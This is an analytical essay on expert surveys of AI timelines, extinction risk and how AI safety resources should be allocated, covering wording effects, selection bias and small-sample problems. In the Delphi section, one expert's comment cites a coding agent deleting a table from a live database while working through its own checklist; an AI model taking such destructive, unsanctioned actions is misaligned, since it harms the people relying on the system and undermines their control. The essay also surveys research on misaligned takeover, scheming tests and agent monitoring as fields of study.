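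Each respondent sees only part of the survey, because most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Some critics mistakenly thought that people had skipped the questions they weren't shown.

Randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question also tests how wording affects their answers. The groups are alike on average, so a difference in answers too large to be chance must come from the wording.

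### Two dates for the same machines

The survey asks about full automation in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when every occupation could be fully automated. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption. The table gives the year in which their combined forecast for each milestone reaches a 50% chance.

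| Wave | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These gaps are hard to defend. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation too. Both questions are about what will be feasible, so slow adoption by employers can't explain the gaps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect people to leave machines that beat them at everything unused for generations. Grace's team can't fully explain the gaps, though they think the different definitions and wordings contribute. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of judges and priests, while "task" makes them think of something a benchmark could measure.

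The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises showed a similar sensitivity when they gave one milestone twice the probability of another that sounded much like it. The choice of question matters a great deal to funders, because one who expects full automation in 2098 has time to train a new generation of researchers, while one who expects it in 2042 may prefer projects that produce results within a few years.

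AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have quoted the earlier HLMI dates far more widely than the later ones. It proposes a single estimate that combines the answers to both questions. This makes selective quotation harder, but readers who see only the combined date won't know that the researchers' answers conflict.

### Four questions about extinction

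In the 2023 survey, nearly every respondent answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Question | Share of respondents | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | about half | 5% |
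| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | about a quarter | 10% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | about a quarter | 5% |
| Chance that the effect of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | nearly all | 5% |

The second question describes one way the first outcome could happen, so its probability can't be higher, yet the median answer was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but both groups were randomly drawn from the same respondents. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

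The effect of the wording is smaller than it looks from the medians. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. IFLScience reports that the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three versions. The 51.4% must be for the question about control, because its median of 10% requires at least half the answers to be that high. The change in wording therefore shifted the share answering at least 10% by at most about 10 percentage points.

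A median also reveals little about the spread of answers. Kauk (2026) reused the raw data for the general question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, but the mean was about three times as high. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines reported the result as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, which leaves out the disempowerment half of the question.

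Grace considers this ambiguity one of the survey's weaknesses. Her team included disempowerment to cover any outcome that effectively ends humanity's future, but can't tell how much of each answer refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and she suspects that the share for literal extinction is low.

A different format might produce much lower numbers. Karger and colleagues (2023) gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's probabilities of extinction were lower by a factor of almost a million. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also finds that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers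 similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's. Her replies make it unlikely that the 5% comes only from rounding, but they don't show which format gets closer to what people believe. AI Impacts could find out by adding the "1 in X" version to the wordings it assigns at random.

### The December 2024 answers

AI Impacts collected responses for its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business outlet Portfolio covered it in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace's team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and after removing people invited by mistake, the team analysed 1,580 responses.

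The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey of 296 researchers in 2019. It was still 2060 in the 2022 wave. It moved to 2047 in the 2023 wave, with ChatGPT released between the two, and to 2042 in 2024.

The median for the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When Grace's team pooled all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The equivalent figure for 2023 works out at between 44% and 48%, so the median doubled because a few more respondents in every hundred gave at least 10%. Some of that change may come from who replied, since the response rate fell by a third.

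These answers predate all the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. The same researchers would probably give earlier dates today, although Todd did not score the AI Impacts forecasts. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 published researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought artificial general intelligence already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. That survey was small, and it defined artificial general intelligence as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a much easier standard to meet than HLMI. It can't replace the 2042 date, but it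 is another reason not to present 2042 as the field's current view.

Researchers at the leading AI companies publish less and less at the six venues, so the survey's sample probably underrepresents the people who see the newest systems first.

### Field's survey of why experts disagree

Field wanted to know why AI researchers disagree, whereas AI Impacts mostly asks them what they expect. Most of the people he emailed were NeurIPS authors, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the Cambridge fellows.

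The 111 respondents rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field based the statements on the main objections to AI safety that a language model had extracted from Vael Gates's 42 interviews with AI researchers. Respondents also said how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning.

| Concept | Share who had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
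|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

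Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. The test also measures vocabulary more than familiarity with the arguments. Although 63% didn't know the term, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to the term's meaning. Many of these experts were also unfamiliar with some standard terms from machine learning.

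Field found the "tool" and "agent" outlooks by looking for statements whose ratings rose and fell together. Views on when to build AGI fitted the same pattern. On a five-point scale of agreement with the statement about turning AIs off, people who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and people who wanted it never to be built averaged 1.8.

This shows that the beliefs are connected, but not that experts fall into two camps. The same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly between the two outlooks. The difference matters to anyone trying to narrow the disagreement, because people in the middle might change their minds after learning one fact, while members of separate camps might have to change several beliefs at once.

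### Whether unfamiliarity lowers concern

Respondents who knew the safety concepts worried more about AI risk. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off misbehaving AIs, compared with 41% of the others.

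Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, a funder could reduce scepticism by paying for courses and explanatory writing.

The evidence for this is thin. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well enough to be counted, so the 15% is roughly four people. The sample also included about seven safety researchers, whose average answer was so low that none of them can have agreed with the statement. If all seven knew the term, about 22% of the others who knew it agreed. That is still below 41%, but the comparison then rests on about 18 people.

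Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it and perhaps to make a career of it. Or a taste for abstract argument might lead people both to read the safety literature and to worry about AI. Field's concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. A sceptic could therefore reverse his argument and say that concern comes from not knowing how AI systems work, but neither correlation can establish who is mistaken.

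Field did run an experiment that bears on the causal question, randomly giving each respondent one of four short readings and then asking them to rate the statements again. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; an essay by Bill Joy on technological dangers; and a near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

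If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, stating them clearly should have had some effect. But the readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. He takes the result as a sign that the two outlooks are robust and that people resist changing them, which fits poorly with his hope that better explanations would reduce scepticism.

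The 2023 AI Impacts survey provides a check with many more people. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median extinction probability of 5%, the same as everyone else. Thinking about a subject isn't the same as reading its literature, but if exposure strongly raised concern, the two medians should differ.

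A better test would offer some randomly chosen researchers a full course on AI safety and survey everyone again a year later. *Forecasting AI Progress* recontacted respondents from the 2016 survey, which shows that following up with the same people is feasible.

### People who decline, and people who reject the question

A common criticism of the AI Impacts surveys is that worried researchers may be more likely to take part. Grace convincingly answers one version of this criticism, that unworried people quit when they reach the questions about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any questions in 2023 finished the survey, and even if everyone who quit was among the least worried, the median answer on extinction would still be 5%.

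In 2024 about 10% of the researchers invited responded, and about half of the respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Without assumptions about the other 90%, it is only possible to conclude that between 5% and 95% of everyone invited would give at least that chance.

Grace therefore relies on indirect evidence. The invitation did not mention risk, and extinction first appeared on the third page. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups responded at similar rates in the 2023 wave. Women, however, took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate would have lowered the result.

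Her best evidence is the 5% median among respondents who had barely thought about the subject, since they are unlikely to have taken the survey because of it. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Together, these facts make it unlikely that a committed minority produced the headline figure.

The more a survey's result depends on people who have hardly considered the question, the less it deserves to be called expert judgement. Publishing a paper on computer vision doesn't give someone special knowledge of how governments would respond to a dangerous AI system. The critic Émile Torres, quoted in BreezyScroll, says that such polls have a poor record of predicting AI breakthroughs. Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and regards them as rough estimates that should prompt more careful analysis. But she argues that governments will act on somebody's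 guess about AI in any case, and that researchers' guesses are better than unstated ones.

Other people object to the questions themselves. In the free-text answers to Field's survey, one respondent wrote that the current approach won't lead to general AI. Another said that the pressing danger is corporations using AI unethically, and a third pointed to slow harms such as inequality and the erosion of a shared view of the world. Respondents can't express these objections on a five-point scale. A 3 on "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" could come from someone who is undecided or from someone who thinks the statement concerns the wrong risks.

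People with strong objections may not reply. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined give their reasons, and only 12 did. Two feared the effects of such research, including more attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. A small informal poll suggested that views like these might account for around 10% of refusals, though Grace thinks that unlikely.

Open questions let such people answer more freely. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and according to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write anything. The response rate was 4%, so non-response is an even bigger problem for this survey. The results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. Surveyors could record both views by letting respondents reject a question's premise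 and explain why.

### What a funder can use

In 2024, about 760 published researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. That is enough to refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously, whatever the non-respondents think. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so researchers don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists.

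Answers about policy are more directly useful. In 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more AI safety research, but 34% preferred faster AI progress over the following five years and 34% preferred slower. Looking ahead 30 years, 83% thought AI-generated false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. These figures don't by themselves show that a funder should favour work on misinformation, because they measure how much concern respondents thought each problem deserved, not how much another grant would achieve.

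A quarter of the 2024 answers were 1% or below, and a quarter were 25% or above. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from this spread that the field agrees on nothing and that outsiders therefore have no consensus to trust. One of his readers replied that the policy should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, which is to try hard to reduce it.

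The reader is right if the decision is whether to work on the problem. But in the earlier example of a funder choosing between alignment and preventing human takeover, the threshold was 15%, so people with estimates of 2% and 17% would make opposite choices. The funder can't make that choice from the AI Impacts numbers, because the general question combines takeover by misaligned AI with every other way AI could end or permanently disempower humanity. To learn how much risk each grant would remove, a funder has to ask people who know the projects, as surveys within the AI safety field try to do.

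## Surveys on where AI safety resources should go

People who work on AI safety are a small group, and many of them know one another and have read the same essays. Surveys of this group can include much more specific questions about spending than surveys of AI researchers in general, but the results depend even more on who was invited.

### The 2026 Summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, runs it. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed people due to attend that year's Summit, and they published the results for the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. They acknowledge that asking for consent added a second selection effect to the one from the invitations.

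They first asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They then asked for the year in which respondents saw a 50% chance of AGI and, optionally, the year for a 25% chance. They defined AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They asked respondents to consider whether machines could do the jobs better and more cheaply than people, and to ignore how quickly employers would adopt the machines.

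| Question | Median | Mean | Middle half | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14% to 50% | 5% to 95% |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2034 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |
| Year with a 25% chance of AGI (48 answers) | 2030 | 2030 | 2028 to 2031 | 2026 to 2040 |

The 25% covers every cause of disaster, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10% that AI Impacts found for AI alone. One respondent said most of their probability came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

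Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still have a major influence, even if the humans of today are gone. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment had a significant chance, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Two people could therefore expect the same future and give very different probabilities because only one of them calls it disempowerment.

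The AGI definition caused a smaller problem. Several respondents said they expected robots to take longer and would have given earlier dates for purely cognitive work. For one respondent, the difference was one to three years.

Respondents said whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks and fields, on a scale from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted it to get more or much more. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-run future go well rather than just avoid disaster, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

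The organisers called that last result perhaps the most surprising for this audience, but it is very close to zero. The 59 people's answers add up to −8, so the average would have been zero if eight of them had each answered one point higher.

In a separate question, respondents could pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth.

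### AGI timelines as a candidate crux

The average for misaligned AI takeover also obscures a disagreement related to AGI timelines. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards giving it more resources, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards giving it fewer. The median date was 2033, so the first group can have had at most 29 members. If, for example, 29 people averaged +0.30 and the other 30 averaged −0.57, the overall average would be −0.14, and a reader who saw only that figure would think the field was almost indifferent.

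Timelines might affect where respondents think resources should go. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 may think that alignment researchers are running out of time and need help now. Someone who expects it in 2042 may think that researchers will probably solve the problem with the resources they already have, so new money should go to risks that fewer people work on. If respondents reasoned this way, evidence about timelines would change what they want to fund.

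The split doesn't prove that timelines influence funding priorities, because people with different timelines may also differ in other ways. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities of existential catastrophe. The correlation was weak (−0.25, or about 6% of the variation) and, with only 59 people, could be due to chance. People who think alignment is hard may also tend to expect AGI soon, and their view of alignment may determine what they want to fund. In that case, news about timelines wouldn't change anyone's answer. Colleagues may also pick up their timelines and funding priorities from one another.

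Attendees' memos for the Summit contain other candidates. Some attendees argued that alignment may be solvable and that developers have substantially reduced the worrying signs in models trained by reinforcement learning. Others thought that current models are meaningfully misaligned and that the same faults would be existentially dangerous in more capable systems. Attendees also disagreed about whether getting AI systems to do alignment research is a real strategy. Someone who thinks it is might see less value in paying for more human researchers, whatever their timelines.

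The organisers could have learned a lot by also asking each person how their answer on misaligned AI would change if they became convinced that AGI would arrive in 2029, or that it wouldn't arrive before 2045. If most people's answers stayed the same in both cases, timelines would not be the crux. The double crux technique ends with the same check.

### Who was invited and what they had read

The organisers described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers in the existential risk and AI safety communities. A commenter on the published results objected that the invitations favoured one cluster of views, which he associated with effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation and Trajan House. He guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

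He also complained that the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with the cluster, asked them to read memos by some of its most central members, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. Several widely read memos had argued for giving more priority to AI-enabled human takeover, the cause with the highest average, and the organisers had put such memos on the reading list.

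One of the organisers replied that some selection was fair for an event about existential risk. He agreed that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had emphasised human takeover, and that some people had answered after reading them. But he thought the critic had overstated the effect. The organisers had highlighted certain memos at first but soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Attendees voted heavily for memos about the risks from aligned AI, while some of the highlighted memos did less well. He also thought many people had probably answered before engaging with the memos or seeing the full agenda, although he didn't have the full data.

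The votes show that the idea was popular with attendees, but not whether it was popular before the memos circulated. If the survey software recorded when each person answered, the organisers could get better evidence by comparing early answers with late ones. A large gap would support the critic and no gap would support the organiser, though this wouldn't settle the matter because early and late respondents may differ in other ways.

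Another commenter thought the organiser had missed the point about selection, because other groups also care about existential risk. He listed MIRI's circle, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study social and multi-agent safety, and people at Anthropic. An attendee judged that about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented.

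This commenter was more concerned about the word "leaders". He thought each group has only a few real thought leaders, so any gathering as large as the Summit averages their answers with many other people's. He suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus. He expected the Summit to do moderately well on this test, though he didn't know the guest list. The test is useful because a critic can point out an assumption that everyone else shares.

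Selection probably also made the median AGI timeline of 2033 earlier than it would be in a broader group of people who have thought carefully about AI. As a third commenter observed, people who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety, and researchers who focus on present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

The organisers disclosed that a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, had written most of their report, and said they had checked all the claims by hand and found no errors. Checking a summary of opinions takes more judgement than checking a median against a spreadsheet. For example, according to the summary of the memos, attendees broadly agreed that the risks from aligned AI deserve far more attention. In the survey, however, the average for human takeover was +0.78, slightly below "more" and well below "much more". Attendees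 may have been more emphatic in the memos than in the survey, but readers who can't see the memos have to trust the summary.

### More of everything, or more at something's expense

Economists use "on the current margin" to refer to the next unit of spending rather than the total. The phrase doesn't specify whether there is any new money. The first critic guessed that some respondents had voted for more of nearly everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget and felt obliged to cut something.

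The two readings can make people who agree look as if they disagree. Suppose the field spends $80 million on misaligned AI takeover and $20 million on human takeover, and two respondents both think the right split is 70 to 30. The first assumes the budget will grow to $150 million, so she wants $105 million and $45 million and answers "more" to both. The second assumes the total will stay at $100 million, so he wants $70 million and $30 million and answers "less" to misaligned AI and "more" to human takeover. Their answers on misaligned AI are +1 and −1, and evidence about AI could not resolve this difference because it comes from their assumptions about the budget.

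If many respondents assumed a fixed budget and took money from a cause that already had plenty, we would expect a slightly negative average even if they didn't think misaligned AI was a small risk. This explains the split by timelines less well, unless respondents with later timelines were also more likely to assume a fixed budget.

Respondents also scored causes for different reasons. One considered all the problems extremely important and scored them mainly by how neglected they seemed. Another wanted fewer resources for AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies will probably deal with it, and more for authoritarian takeover because those agencies might cause it. A low score can therefore mean that the respondent thinks the risk is small, that the field already spends enough on it, or that somebody else will handle it.

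The survey's categories also caused difficulty. One respondent wanted many more resources to go to slowing or pausing AI development, which wasn't on the list. Another regarded work on digital sentience as part of better futures, although the survey treated them separately.

An organiser could avoid most of this by specifying sums. Respondents could divide an extra $100 million between the causes, and then say where they would cut if the field lost $20 million. The first answer would show which causes they want to expand, and the second which ones they think already have too much funding.

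### Bensinger's two risk questions

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, or had recently left OpenAI, and 44 replied. He used two questions to separate the size of a risk from the value of one kind of work on it.

Both questions concerned the chance that the future will be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. The cause in the first was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and in the second it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

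A funder can learn something from the gap between a respondent's two answers that neither answer shows alone. One respondent gave 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, and explained that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave 80% and 70%. The first respondent was more worried about misaligned AI, but the second had much more reason to fund technical research. A funder who saw only the answers to the second question would have ranked them in the wrong order for that decision.

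In the first question, Bensinger asked people to compare the real world with one that made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years. The answers don't measure the value of an ordinary grant, because someone could think that such an effort would remove most of the danger and that another $10 million would remove almost none.

"Drastically" was also ambiguous. Bensinger would have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's potential value as an existential catastrophe, while other people took the word to mean the loss of nearly all of it. When a reader suggested stating a percentage, Bensinger agreed that it would probably have been better.

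He published the individual answers with people's employers but not their names, so that anyone could analyse them. They show that the averages depended heavily on who took part. On the second question, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a mean of 80%, while those who named another employer had a mean of 28%. The Summit organisers could answer some of their critics with a similar breakdown by school of thought, provided the groups were large enough to keep people anonymous.

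### Rating 105 research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ran a survey whose question specified a fixed sum of money. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 20 categories and 105 narrower areas. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose the categories they knew about and rated the areas within them on two five-point scales, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5).

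For importance, respondents rated the claim that solving an area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated the claim that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

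| Rank | Area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for persuasion, situational awareness, scheming and deception | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
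| 4 | Monitoring what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Evaluations of cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 44 | Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Practical work on measuring and monitoring AI systems ranked highest, and general theory about how neural networks learn ranked last. All the areas involving interactions between AI agents were in the top 30.

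Multiplying the ratings makes some sense, because the value of a grant is roughly the benefit of solving a problem times the share of the problem that the money solves. But the ratings record how strongly people agree with a statement, not how large an effect they expect. An area that could prevent human extinction and one that could prevent an accident with 200 deaths might both get a 5 for importance, so a funder who cares mainly about existential catastrophe couldn't use the ratings to tell them apart.

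The budget in the question, $10 million over two years, also affects the ranking. Access control, which helps prevent model theft, tied for third on importance among the 76 ranked areas but came 44th overall, because raters doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately and suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years. With $200 million over five years, the ranking might have been quite different.

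Each rating assumed a fresh $10 million, so respondents never had to choose between areas. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or more on both scales. This is a weaker signal for funders than O'Brien and colleagues take it to be. They recruited mainly by inviting people whose papers exemplified the areas on the list, and respondents then picked the categories they knew best. Many people were probably rating their own field, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much this raised the scores.

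### How far to trust the ranking

The survey produced 546 assessments, or about five per area. Six of the top ten areas had only three or four ratings for importance. For the area in first place, four people rated tractability but only three rated importance. If the fourth person had given importance a 3, the area would have tied for fourth place, and if they had given it a 2, it would have tied for eighth. The area in sixth place had 16 ratings on each scale and very little disagreement, so a funder has more reason to trust its score than the first-place area's.

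O'Brien and colleagues also report how much the raters disagreed, measured by variance (roughly, the average squared distance from the mean). The variance is zero when all raters give the same rating and about 4 when half choose 1 and half choose 5. The table lists some of the areas with the most disagreement and, in the last row, the area with the least.

| Area | Variance in importance | Variance in tractability |
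|---|---|---|
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 2.63 | 2.97 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 2.95 | 2.17 |
| Datacentre security | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 1.30 | 2.70 |
| Interpretability foundations | 2.55 | 1.29 |
| Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities | 0.38 | 0.20 |

These figures are more useful than the promise scores for finding cruxes. Twelve people rated verifiable architectures, which are AI systems designed so that engineers can prove things about how they behave. The average ratings were middling (3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability), but the high variances show that the raters disagreed widely. Their disagreement may be related to one in Cottier and Shah's diagram, about whether advanced AI will be so hard to correct that safety will require something close to proof.

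The disagreement about feature and circuit analysis, the study of what individual parts of a neural network do, resembles the one between Cotra and Hubinger. But raters mostly agreed on the value of validating and applying interpretability methods, which ranked 13th. A funder who is unsure about interpretability could start by paying for tests of whether existing methods work, because the results would also help settle the dispute about circuits.

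The two separate scales show what raters disagreed about in each area. On limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks, they differed more about whether $10 million would help than about whether the work matters, and the reverse was true for the foundations of interpretability. With only five to eight raters per area, these contrasts are only suggestive, and raters weren't asked to justify their ratings. O'Brien and colleagues recommend follow-up workshops to find out the reasons.

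Some of the advice to funders doesn't follow from the ratings. IAPS's *Expert Survey* summary recommends immediate funding for "scalable oversight tools" and other areas, and describes them all as having strong expert consensus. But the five areas in the survey's scalable oversight category ranked 32nd, 43rd, 47th, 63rd and 69th. The recommendation may refer to monitoring AI agents, which ranked fourth and did have strong consensus, but a funder who read only the summary could easily fund the wrong area.

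The published list of the 15 most promising areas has a similar mistake. Areas were supposed to average at least 4 on both scales to qualify, but two of the 15 fall short on tractability. The list also omits two areas that meet the standard, including work on aligning AI with the values of many different groups.

The remaining 29 areas have no rank because two or fewer people rated their importance or tractability. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. O'Brien and colleagues had balanced their invitations across the categories, and they contacted 45 more experts when they saw the gaps, but too few replied. Respondents also proposed 16 research directions that weren't on the list.

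The two surveys barely overlap, because IAPS left out governance and policy, the kind of work that Summit respondents most wanted to expand. The Summit's top priority was AI-enabled human takeover. The closest match in the IAPS survey, "methods for mitigating power concentration in AI", was one of the 29 areas without a rank. A funder who wanted to act on the +0.78 would still have to find people who know that work and ask them what $10 million could do.

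## A three-round Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The raters in O'Brien's survey each answered once and alone, so nobody learned why they disagreed about verifiable architectures or datacentre security. In a Delphi study, experts see one another's answers and reasons between rounds, so they can learn why they disagree. The answers are anonymous, so a junior researcher's argument can count for as much as a famous professor's. The exchange should also clear up disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently.

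*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the method to compare 24 kinds of risk from AI, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. The team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts judged how severe the harm would be over the next five years, which people and industries were most vulnerable, and who was responsible for dealing with it.

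### How one rating changed

For one item, the experts rated how vulnerable the education sector is to multi-agent risks, which arise when many AI systems interact. They used a scale from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). One expert first chose 2 ("minimally vulnerable"). Before the next round, the team showed the panel histograms of the ratings, along with the anonymous comments and a summary of them. After reading the others' comments, this expert changed the rating to 4 ("highly vulnerable").

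The expert reasoned that students, teachers and administrators now all use AI tools, and that many schools lack the resources to oversee them. The expert also said that interacting AI systems could leak sensitive student records, combine them across platforms, or repeat one another's mistakes in course materials.

Other experts read their peers' comments and kept their ratings. One continued to rate governments and regulators "minimally responsible" for AI-enabled fraud, arguing that their job is to make other people deal with it, just as a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court. Another objected to a line in a language model's summary on misaligned AI, which reported the view that AI has no goals of its own. The expert argued that when a coding agent deletes a table from a live database while working through its own checklist, this conflicts with human goals, whatever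 one calls it.

These comments show people engaging with reasons, but the team picked a few clear and distinctive ones for each risk, so they can't show how common this was. The paper's text doesn't include a figure for how far ratings moved between rounds. That is a serious omission in a Delphi study, because readers can't tell whether the second and third rounds changed the results. The team has published the data, so somebody else could calculate the changes.

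Even large changes in the answers wouldn't prove that the experts had learned something. A person who sees that most peers answered 4 may move to 4 because the peers' arguments are persuasive or because disagreeing is uncomfortable. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with famous experts but not the pressure to match the majority shown in a histogram. In the experiment by Bojke and colleagues, revising answers also did not improve accuracy. The survey software in the AI risk study worked against changes by filling in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them alone.

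An organiser could test for conformity by showing a random half of the panel only the comments and the other half only the histogram. If the histogram alone changed people's answers just as much, the written reasons probably had little effect.

### Who took part and who left

To qualify, experts needed at least two years' work on AI risk or governance, or three substantial research contributions. The team invited 826 people from its own database and from participants' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 participants presumably came through a public self-nomination form or the team's professional networks, for which a response rate can't be calculated. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who put themselves forward for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Of those who gave their region, 79% were in North America or Europe, and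 only nine people said they worked for a frontier AI company.

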